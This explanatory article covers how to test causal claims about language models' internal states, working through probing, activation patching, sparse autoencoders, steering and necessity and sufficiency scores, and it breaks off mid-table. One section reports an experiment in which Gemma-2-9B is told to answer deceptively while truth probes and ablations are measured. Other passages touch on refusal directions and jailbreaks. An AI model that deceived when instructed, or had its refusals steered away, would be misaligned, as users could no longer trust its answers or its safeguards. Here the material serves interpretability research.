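# How to verify that a model's internal states cause its outputs, whatever the technique used

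## What does it mean to say that an internal state causes an output?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network between its input and its output. When a chatbot refuses a request or completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", researchers look for the internal values responsible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the field's aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour. Many findings amount to the claim that some state inside the network causes some part of its output. Researchers reach such claims by different techniques, and we need to be clear about what "causes" means in a neural network before we can compare the evidence.

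### Layers, activations and interventions

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Layers then rewrite these lists one after another. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call each of these numbers a neuron.

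Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network of this layered kind as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. In a language model, Y is a list of scores, one for each token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

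An internal state is any value between X and Y: one activation, a whole layer, a direction (roughly, a weighted sum of many activations), a group of attention heads. An intervention sets such a state to a chosen value during a run and lets everything downstream proceed as usual. The notation is do(z = z₂), where z is the state and z₂ the value the experimenter imposes. Mueller and colleagues measure the effect by running the model twice on the same input x and comparing an output metric m:

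effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value the state takes without intervention. Suppose the metric is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". If the metric is 4 in the normal run and 1 after the intervention, the effect is 3.

Four techniques supply much of the evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Activation patching copies a state from one run into another and measures the change in output. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Steering shifts behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the activations. Patching and steering are interventions, while probes and autoencoders, used alone, only describe the model's activations.

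### Readable, used, and the mechanism

People who say that a state "represents" or "encodes" refusal may mean any of three things. The first is that refusal is readable from the state, so someone who knew the state could predict whether the model will refuse. The second is that the model uses the state, so changing the state would change the refusal. The third is that the state is the mechanism of refusal. This claim adds an account of what the state carries and how later layers use it, and it usually implies that the model produces refusal only in this way.

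An internal state can predict a network's output even if the network doesn't use that state to produce it. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, which are equal in all the available data. It has two internal states, h1 = a and h2 = b, and its output is h1. A probe trained on h2 predicts the output perfectly on this data, but setting h2 to the opposite value does not change the output.

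| Run | a | b | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set h2 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set h1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe correctly shows that the output can be read from h2, because b always matches a in this data and a determines the output. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish h1 from h2, since probes on the two would score identically. An intervention would, and so would an input on which a and b differ.

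Geiger, Lu and colleagues make the same argument in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), using a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no causal role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions or other methods must then confirm.

Results are less clear-cut in trained models than in the toy example. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes on the full activations were almost perfect at every layer of both models. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B. In the part of BAGEL that interprets its input, neither a single direction nor a subspace of several dimensions gave a selective effect, which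 the paper attributes to the information being entangled with the model's general capacity. This doesn't prove that BAGEL ignores the information, but it does show that the near-perfect probe results did not reveal the difference between the two models.

Showing that a network uses a state does not establish the mechanism, because it leaves open what the state does. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network adds four numbers. One state holds the sum of the first two, another holds the sum of the last two, and the network adds the two states to produce the output. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, both states hold 7 and the output is 14. Integrated gradients, a method that scores each state's contribution to the output, gives both states a score of 7. The scores show that the network uses both states equally, but not that each state sums a different pair of numbers.

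*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes variables that can be perturbed from variables that the model causally uses. Perturbing a state may change the output regardless of what the state represents, so a changed output is not enough to show that the model uses a particular variable. The paper therefore calls for a control that tests whether the effect is specific to that variable.

### Causes as handles

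The philosopher James Woodward defended an interventionist account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in at least some background circumstances, provided that the intervention affects Y only through X. Geiger and colleagues give a similar formal definition, in which X causes Y in a model if changing X changes Y while all the other variables are held fixed at some setting.

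Suppose the toy network instead outputs 1 whenever h1 or h2 is 1. On the input (1, 1), setting either state alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Testing each state alone would therefore suggest that neither affects the output. Aaron Mueller, in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), calls this overdetermination and warns that the usual experiments, which compare the output with and without a single change, will systematically miss such causes. Geiger and colleagues' definition covers them because of the words "some setting", since h1 does make a difference when h2 is 0.

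*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every downstream neuron, which just reproduces the network's architecture. So the claim that a state causes the output is, on its own, close to trivially true of most states in a network. It becomes worth testing when it specifies the size of the effect, the inputs and the behaviour affected.

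### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. Evidence from one level is not in general enough to answer a question at the level above it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to interpretability, using refusal as its running example.

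At the level of association, a researcher records which prompts the model refuses and tests whether an internal state h predicts refusal y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, this supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer containing h. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier state might cause both h and the refusal.

At the level of intervention, the researcher sets h to some value h′ and compares p(y | do(h = h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that intervening on h changes the refusal rate under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues caution that this does not establish whether the model can also refuse through other mechanisms, or whether the effect would hold under new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

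A counterfactual question is about one particular event. For example, if a jailbreak prompt got a model to comply with a harmful request, we can ask what change to the model's activations on that prompt would have made it refuse. An average over many prompts cannot answer this, because an intervention that raises the overall refusal rate may not change the response to that prompt.

Joshi and colleagues think researchers often move up the levels without noticing. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. This figure is rough because a language model made the initial annotations, under human oversight, and the coding relies on what verbs such as "encodes" conventionally suggest.

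### Counterfactuals in a system one can run again

Medical researchers cannot directly test claims at the counterfactual level. If a patient takes aspirin and the headache goes away, nobody can go back and check whether it would have gone away without the pill. Researchers instead compare groups of patients and learn an average effect.

Geiger and colleagues call neural networks "completely closed and controlled systems." A researcher with access to the model can record every activation and set any of them. Asiaee notes that the activations and output are deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed. The researcher can therefore run the same prompt again and change one state while keeping everything upstream the same.

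In the simplest case, an unobserved intervention on a network is one that nobody has run yet, so running it would show what the model outputs. This seems hard to reconcile with the claim in Joshi and colleagues' abstract that counterfactuals "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", because they define the counterfactual as what the model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention.

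Joshi and colleagues start from the standard three-step recipe for counterfactuals. *Abduction* infers the background factors that explain what happened, *action* makes the change, and *prediction* works out the consequences with the background factors held fixed. As an example, they ask what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs only the action step, and lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction need.

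This objection fails for raw activations and output scores. The prompt and the weights fix every activation, so there is nothing left to infer by abduction. The network itself is the structural model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) treats the computation graph as the causal graph, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) calls this framing standard. Prediction then only requires running the remaining layers. The average effect that a patching study reports is the mean of individual counterfactuals that the experimenter has already computed, whereas medical researchers can estimate the average effect but can't observe the individual counterfactuals.

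Verifying a counterfactual does not guarantee that it explains anything. In the Eiffel Tower case, we can know the answer without an experiment if later layers receive only what layer 5 passes on. Replacing all of layer 5's activations with those from the Colosseum prompt must then give that prompt's output, "Rome" if that is how the model completes it. We learn almost nothing from this result, because it would be the same wherever in the network the model handled location.

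A model's token scores are deterministic, but chatbots usually pick each token by a random draw, so whether an internal state caused a particular reply also depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. A model might refuse a certain prompt half the time, both normally and after an intervention. If the sampler refuses whenever its random number falls below 0.5 in both conditions, the intervention never changes the reply for the same random number. If it refuses below 0.5 in the normal run and above 0.5 after the intervention, the intervention changes every reply. Counting refusals can't distinguish these two samplers. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point that two causal models can agree about every intervention but disagree about counterfactuals.

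They address this by writing the random draw as noise added to each score, with the highest total winning, and holding the noise fixed while the network changes. For text that already exists, they infer noise that would have produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes how an experimenter who generates the text can store the noise and replay it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of this kind of noise is partly a convention, but a study can state which kind it uses.

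Joshi and colleagues have a point about concepts. To test "What would the model have said if its honesty had been lower?" on a network, a researcher needs a mapping from activations to honesty and a rule for turning "lower honesty" back into particular activations. If the label "honest" always goes with a = b = 1 in the original toy network, then h1 and h2 are equally good candidates for the honesty state on that data. For the input (1, 1), a researcher who maps honesty to h1 finds that without honesty the output would have been 0, while one who maps it to h2 finds that it would have been 1. Both computations are exact, but their results contradict each other because the researchers chose different mappings. Rerunning the computations on the same data can't settle which state tracks honesty.

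Controlled supervision helps with this, because labelled inputs on which a and b differ would show which state follows the label. The abstract's claim is therefore too broad as worded, but sound for the concept-level statements that people usually care about. Joshi and colleagues also place the necessity of a component on one prompt at the counterfactual level, but testing it takes a single extra run once the study has said what replaces the component. Whether the component is the *only* route to the behaviour is a separate question, which their appendix treats as a problem of ruling out alternatives rather than reaching a higher level.

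### What method-neutral means

A standard for causal claims is method-neutral if researchers can apply it without first deciding what a network's internals really are. Such a standard is hard to write because many of the field's terms already assume an answer. Joshi and colleagues list four things that "feature" can refer to: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or a node in a circuit. A standard that required finding "the right feature" would assume one of these meanings before any experiment was run.

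The effect formula given earlier applies to any state z that has a rule for computing it and a rule for setting it. For a neuron, both rules are trivial. To set a direction, the experimenter changes the activations along it and leaves the rest alone. For an autoencoder feature, the experimenter must also decide what to do with the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Mueller and colleagues use this causal framework to survey neurons, heads, whole layers and learned directions, but argue that some of these units suit some purposes better than others.

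Asiaee applies the common form both to claims that a component supports a behaviour and to claims that a simpler model behaves like the original. He writes each evaluation as the average of a bounded score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. These distributions are part of the claim. In one of his examples, the experimenter swaps each internal variable between two runs with some probability, and a test that swaps 10 per cent of them supports a different and weaker claim than a test that swaps half.

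Whatever technique produced the finding, someone who claims that a state causes an output must specify how to compute the state, how to set it and to what value, which inputs to use, and which output metric to measure. A probing study can show how to compute the state without testing whether the model uses it. An intervention is needed because the claim is causal, so someone who claims only that refusal is readable from layer 12 does not have to intervene on anything.

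The standard can be applied whatever units an explanation uses, but it assumes the interventionist idea of a cause and enough access to the model to change its activations. Rival explanations that use different units may fit the same interventions equally well, so the standard may not single out one of them.

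## What can probing, patching, sparse features and steering each show?

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to compute a state, and patching and steering to set one. They often combine these techniques, so it helps to know what each contributes by itself.

### Probing and amnesic probing

To train a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs a model on text in which every word has a label (noun, verb and so on), records the activations at one layer, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The classifier is usually linear, so it computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on words held back from training and compares it with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

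*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this for BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. A probe on BERT's final activations identified the part of speech with 92 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 32 per cent. Another probe identified the words that begin a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 59 per cent.

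Both properties are therefore readable from the final layer, unless the probes learned the labels themselves. Control tasks can check for this. A low score is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This inference is reasonable in their main experiment, where only a linear step remains between the activations and the predicted word, but not earlier in a network, where later layers may extract information that a linear probe misses.

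To find out whether BERT uses what the probes find, they removed it:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the directions the probe relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, the new activations are h′ = h − (w·h)w, and the weighted sum w·h′ is then zero for every word.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, delete its directions too, and repeat until no probe beats the baseline by more than a point.
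4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts words.

In the first version of the test, the input includes the word that BERT has to predict, so its normal accuracy is 94.1 per cent. Deleting part-of-speech information cut this to 61.9 per cent. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7 per cent, so most of the loss came from which directions were deleted, not how many. When the input left out the word, accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It dropped from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns.

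Deleting information about where phrases begin had no such effect. Accuracy rose slightly, to 94.2 per cent, even though the probe had found this information easily. The result supports only the claim that the model's last step doesn't use the information. It doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, because deleting the same information from layers 5 to 7 did reduce accuracy when the word was hidden.

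A fall in accuracy might also mean that the procedure deleted more than the property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74 per cent for syntactic dependencies (each word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence), so in that case the deletion had removed other information.

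The results depend heavily on the method of deletion. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Deleting dependencies with the original method took 779 projections, although BERT represents each token with only 768 numbers. Random deletion on that scale did even more damage than targeted deletion, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses dependencies. With two other methods, which delete only one direction per label, targeted deletion did more damage than random deletion for all three properties.

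The gentler methods also gave much smaller effects. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study, but by 7 with one of the newer methods and 4 with the other. All of these experiments support the claim that BERT uses this information, but the measured effects differ by up to a factor of eight, so the size of such an effect means little without a description of how the information was deleted.

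Even a clean deletion of a property from a model's internal states shows only that the model does worse without it. To show how the model uses the property, an experimenter has to change it to a different value, say from noun to verb, and predict the new output.

### Activation patching

For an example of patching, consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes it with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right completion is "John". The first sentence is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt. The experiment takes three runs:

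1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state with its saved value from the clean run.

A convenient metric is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which researchers call the logit difference. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives the usual formula for the share of the clean behaviour that the patch brings back:

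recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) × 100%

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 0 in the patched run. Recovery is then 3/6, or 50 per cent.

An experimenter can also patch the other way, copying a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this noising, and calls the version that restores the behaviour denoising. Noising tests whether a state is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

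Restoring and disrupting patches can give different answers about the same component. Suppose the output is right only if components A and B are both right. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, while disrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A works and disrupting A does nothing, because B is still intact. In the first case, A may hold relevant information that has no effect without B, so a restoring patch that leaves the output unchanged doesn't show that the information was encoded elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, says that it does.

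Restoring a single late component can also make it look like the whole explanation. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's clean value reflects what the head did. Disrupting each component in turn shows that the behaviour depends on both.

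Patching in either direction tests only the effects of the difference between the two prompts. Both sentences about Mary and John are in English and call for a name, so patching will not find the components that recognise English or make a name likely. To find those, the experimenter would need a corrupted prompt that is not in English or does not call for a name.

The metric can also mislead. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model so badly that it no longer preferred either name would give a logit difference of 0, and hence 50 per cent recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the scores of the individual answers to catch this. They still trust the logit difference more than probability, which can change by 1 or by 40 percentage points for the same change in score, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)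 compared the two metrics on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family, and found that the last token of the sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues used this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which was, as far as they knew, the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. On 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

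The researchers began at the output and worked backwards. They mainly used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another chosen component without changing its effect on the rest of the network. The replacement values came from similar sentences with three unrelated names. They first found three "name mover" heads near the end of the network, which copy a name from the sentence into the output. When they patched the signal from four earlier heads to the name movers, the name movers paid more attention to the repeated name, which showed that the four heads normally reduce that attention. Those four heads relied on heads that respond to repetition. The model therefore seemed to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

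The final circuit had 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other attention heads with averages, 87 per cent of the logit difference remained. This is good evidence that the 26 heads, together with the parts of the network the experiment left unchanged, were enough to produce most of the preference on these sentences.

The 87 per cent figure was weaker evidence that the team had found everything the model could use. When they removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because "backup" heads that normally did something else took over the copying. Testing only for necessity would have led them to conclude that the name movers didn't matter. The team added the backup heads to the circuit, then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. The worst set produced a discrepancy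 of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had also come close to the full model's performance, so the 87 per cent figure was not enough to tell which circuit was the better account.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The prediction is still valuable because it tested what the heads do on sentences unlike those used to find them.

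GPT-2 Small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of 2022. Interest in the task has outlasted interest in the model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task again to look for signs of the model's mistakes among the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues looked for their circuit among attention heads, which are units that the model's designers created. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of units from the activations. In its basic form it computes

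f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

where h is the list of activations, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to that feature. W, b, c and the directions are all learned. Training adjusts them to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises many features being active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The model's output does not appear in this loss, so a direction can become a feature because it helps reconstruct the activations, even if later layers don't use it.

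Researchers then try to describe each feature. They collect the passages on which it is most active, write a description such as "mentions of French cities", and check whether the description predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi and colleagues class this as associational evidence, because a description that passes the check identifies which inputs activate the feature but not what the feature does to the output. They also point out that training the dictionary finds one set of sparse features that reconstructs the activations well, which does not show that these are the only features or that they are the model's own concepts.

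To test whether feature i affects the output, an experimenter can ablate it by subtracting its contribution from the activations, which leaves h − fᵢdᵢ, and then run the rest of the model. This preserves the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. To steer with the feature, the experimenter adds a multiple of dᵢ to h instead.

The choice of which output to measure also matters. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied how three models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B, represent four relations between words: synonyms, antonyms, more general terms (dog to animal) and more specific terms (dog to beagle). They trained a probe to tell the relations apart, picked the few hundred autoencoder features with the largest weights in the probe, and ablated those features or injected them into sentences about unrelated words. They measured the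 probe's margin, which is its score for the relation in question minus its highest score for any other relation.

In Llama, ablating the antonym features made the probe stop answering "antonym" in 62 per cent of cases, and injecting them raised the share of "antonym" answers by 79 percentage points. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. Diera and Scherp rightly declined to claim any effect on the words the model predicts. They selected the features by their weight in the probe and then measured the effect on that same probe, so the experiment shows that these features drive the probe's answers but doesn't show whether they change Llama's own.

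In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a preprint from September 2026, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in one experiment. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They also took an existing probe that separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

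They ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. They also ranked them by gradient, which estimates how much the gap between the scores of "True" and "False" would change if the feature became slightly more active. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many of the model's answers flipped.

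| Features ablated (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's reading on these prompts | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's reading three times as far as ablating the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. An experimenter who measured only the probe's reading would have wrongly concluded that the probe-aligned features had more effect on the answers. Ablating the probe-aligned features also removed more of the activations, so a smaller intervention does not explain why they flipped fewer answers. All the model's answers remained either "True" or "False", so the flips do not come from garbled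 output.

Tiwari and colleagues say that the shift in the probe's reading runs opposite to the change in behaviour. The first row of their table contradicts this, since that set had the largest effect on both. It is more accurate to say that the probe's reading is an unreliable guide to behaviour. The paper's title also suggests more than the experiment found. When they removed the probe's entire direction from the activations, 18.1 per cent of the answers flipped, so the model does use something along that direction. Their results count against picking out the responsible features by alignment alone.

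Two details weaken the result further. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent, a much smaller gap. The flips also went almost entirely one way. In a test on 800 statements, the model had answered "True" to 710, and ablation turned 86 of those answers to "False" while changing only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features may carry the model's assessment of whether a statement is true, as the paper supposes, or they may push the model towards the word "True". The experiment used only one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, and can't distinguish between these possibilities.

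### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher needs a direction v. One common method is to take the average activations on prompts that produce a behaviour, such as refusal, and subtract the average on prompts that don't. Probes and autoencoders can also supply directions. The researcher then replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and measures how the behaviour's frequency changes with α.

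If refusals become more common as α grows, then adding v at that layer increases refusal on the prompts tested. That may be enough for someone who only wants a model that refuses more, but it does not show that the model uses v when it refuses without steering.

Steering can change the output through a state the model doesn't ordinarily use. In a toy network whose output is h1 + h3, where h3 is 0 on every ordinary input, adding 1 to h3 always raises the output by 1. But h3 carries no information about ordinary inputs, and fixing it at 0 would change none of their outputs, so the network doesn't use it on those inputs. Steering can also work with a direction that merely includes the one the model uses. If the model uses direction u, and v is the sum of u and an unrelated direction, then adding v also adds u. Patching a single direction or a small subspace has similar problems, and *Is This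 the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls the result an "interpretability illusion".

A probe can also be highly accurate even though adding its direction to the model's activations does not reliably change behaviour, as in cases that Joshi and colleagues point to.

To support the claim that the model uses v, a researcher should remove it from prompts that produce the behaviour without steering. Tiwari and colleagues ran this kind of test on the full probe direction, and removing it flipped about 18 per cent of Gemma's answers. Adding and removing the same features can give quite different results. In Diera and Scherp's experiment on Llama, injecting the features for "more general term" raised the probe's answers for that relation by 69 percentage points, but ablating them turned the probe's answer from right to wrong on only 35 per cent of the sentences that express the relation.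 Diera and Scherp attribute this to the information being spread redundantly over many features. If removing v has no effect, the model may not use v, or it may have a backup like the one in the IOI circuit.

| Technique | Quantity measured | Claim that a positive result supports | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Accuracy on held-out examples, compared with a baseline | The property is readable from this layer | Remove or change the property and measure the model's output |
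| Amnesic probing | Loss of task accuracy, compared with random deletion | The rest of the model uses the deleted information | Change the property to another value and predict the new output |
| Patching, clean into corrupted | Share of the clean behaviour recovered | The state is sufficient to restore the behaviour on these prompts | Disrupt the state in the clean run |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | Share of the clean behaviour lost | The state is necessary for the behaviour on these prompts | Restore the state in the corrupted run and look for backups |
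| Sparse autoencoder alone | Reconstruction error and accuracy of the descriptions | The description predicts when the feature is active | Ablate or add the feature and measure the model's output |
| Ablating autoencoder features | Change in the model's output, compared with random features | These features affect the output on these inputs | Predict the effect of the features on new inputs |
| Steering | Change in behaviour as the strength increases | Adding the direction changes the behaviour | Remove the direction where the behaviour occurs without steering |

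## Which tests apply whatever the technique?

Researchers can test a causal claim in the same way whether they draw it from a probe's accuracy or from the percentage of a behaviour that a patch recovers, even though they can't convert the first number into the second. They pick an input, intervene on a state, score the output, repeat this many times and average the scores.

### One form for most causal claims

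Asiaee writes this mean as

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X ~ D and I ~ Π

D is the declared distribution of inputs, and Π is the declared distribution of interventions. Y is a score between 0 and 1, and E is the mean over all inputs and interventions that could be drawn from D and Π. θ is the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. A real study uses only a sample of inputs and interventions, so its estimate of θ also needs a confidence interval.

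For the claim that restoring a certain attention head makes GPT-2 Small answer "Mary" again, D is a set of paired sentences, Π contains one intervention (copying that head's output from the clean run), and Y is the share of the clean behaviour that returns. A claim about a single prompt has the same form, with a D that contains only that prompt. Claims of uniqueness, such as "The model refuses only through this direction", don't fit this form because they also cover every other state, including untested ones, and an average over the tested states can't settle them.

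Asiaee calls claims like the one about the attention head "component-effect claims". His other class is "fidelity claims", in which a simpler model, such as a pruned network or a hand-written set of rules, is claimed to behave like the full network even when an experimenter changes the internal states of both. To test fidelity, the researcher needs one rule for translating the network's activations into the simpler model's variables, and another for translating an intervention on those variables into an intervention on the network. Y is then the disagreement between the two outputs, and fidelity is 1 minus the mean of Y.

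In one experiment, Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and used several methods to cut one layer from 512 neurons to 256. He then swapped some of the remaining neurons' activations between two images, made the matching swap in the full network, and checked whether both networks named the same digit.

| How he reduced the layer | Agreement, each neuron swapped with probability 0.1 | Agreement, probability 0.5 |
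|---|---|---|
| Kept the neurons whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merged neurons using learned maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Kept neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The first column alone is not enough to show that the three small networks are faithful to the original, since even a random half of the neurons reached 95 per cent. This is probably because a few swaps rarely change which digit either network predicts, so the two agree for the same reason they agree on ordinary images. Measured fidelity also depends on how it is scored. In a separate check with half the neurons swapped, fidelity was 67 per cent when Asiaee compared the networks' predicted digits and 58 per cent when he compared their probabilities for all ten digits.

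### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues propose three scores for component effects that apply to a neuron, a direction, an autoencoder feature or a whole circuit. Let S be the state, B the behaviour and M the output metric, averaged over prompts that call for B.

necessity = 1 − (mean M with S ablated) / (mean M intact)

sufficiency = (mean M with everything outside S ablated) / (mean M intact)

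specificity = |effect on B| / (sum of |effects| on B and the control behaviours)

The effect on a behaviour is the average fall in its metric when the experimenter ablates S.

Suppose the metric is a logit difference that averages 4.0 in the intact model, 1.0 with S ablated and 2.4 with only S active. Necessity is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75 and sufficiency is 2.4/4.0 = 0.60. Ablating S lowers the metric on the target behaviour by 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. If it also lowers the metric by 0.5 on one control behaviour and 0.25 on another, specificity is 3.0/(3.0 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.80.

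Suppose the metric falls to 0 with everything ablated. If the contributions of S and the rest of the network simply added up, S would contribute 3.0 in both tests and both scores would be 0.75. S contributes only 2.4 by itself, which gives the score of 0.60, so the other 0.6 of the 3.0 depends on S and the rest of the network working together.

The formulas can be very misleading if the metric doesn't fall to 0 when everything is ablated. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly when intact and guesses when everything is ablated. If it relies on S completely, ablating S lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent, and necessity is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44. An empty set of components has a sufficiency of 0.56. A study can avoid this by reporting the metric with everything ablated and subtracting it from the other figures. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing S with random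 components of the same size, which would also expose the problem.

Specificity depends on which controls the experimenter picks and how many. A state that affects every behaviour equally scores 0.33 with two controls and 0.10 with nine, so a score of 0.80 has to be judged against the number of controls. The metrics must share a scale, since adding a change in accuracy to a change in logit difference gives a meaningless total. The formula also averages each effect before taking its absolute value, so effects in opposite directions cancel. If ablating S raises a control metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the measured effect is zero.

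Barez and colleagues also describe two ways to test sufficiency. In their formula, the experimenter ablates everything outside S. In their appendix, the experimenter uses a restoring patch, copying S from a clean run into a corrupted one and checking whether the behaviour appears. These tests can give opposite results. Suppose component A passes a name to component B, which writes it to the output. If the experimenter restores A in a corrupted run, B receives the name and writes it, so the behaviour comes back completely. If the experimenter holds everything outside A at its ablated value, B can't write the name, and A's sufficiency is 0. A sufficiency score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study says whether later components could change in response to S.

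Restoring patches also have an arithmetic problem. The usual recovery ratio divides the patch's gain by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and the gap is close to zero on any pair of prompts that the model barely tells apart. Here is a made-up example with three pairs:

| Pair | Clean minus corrupted | Patched minus corrupted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
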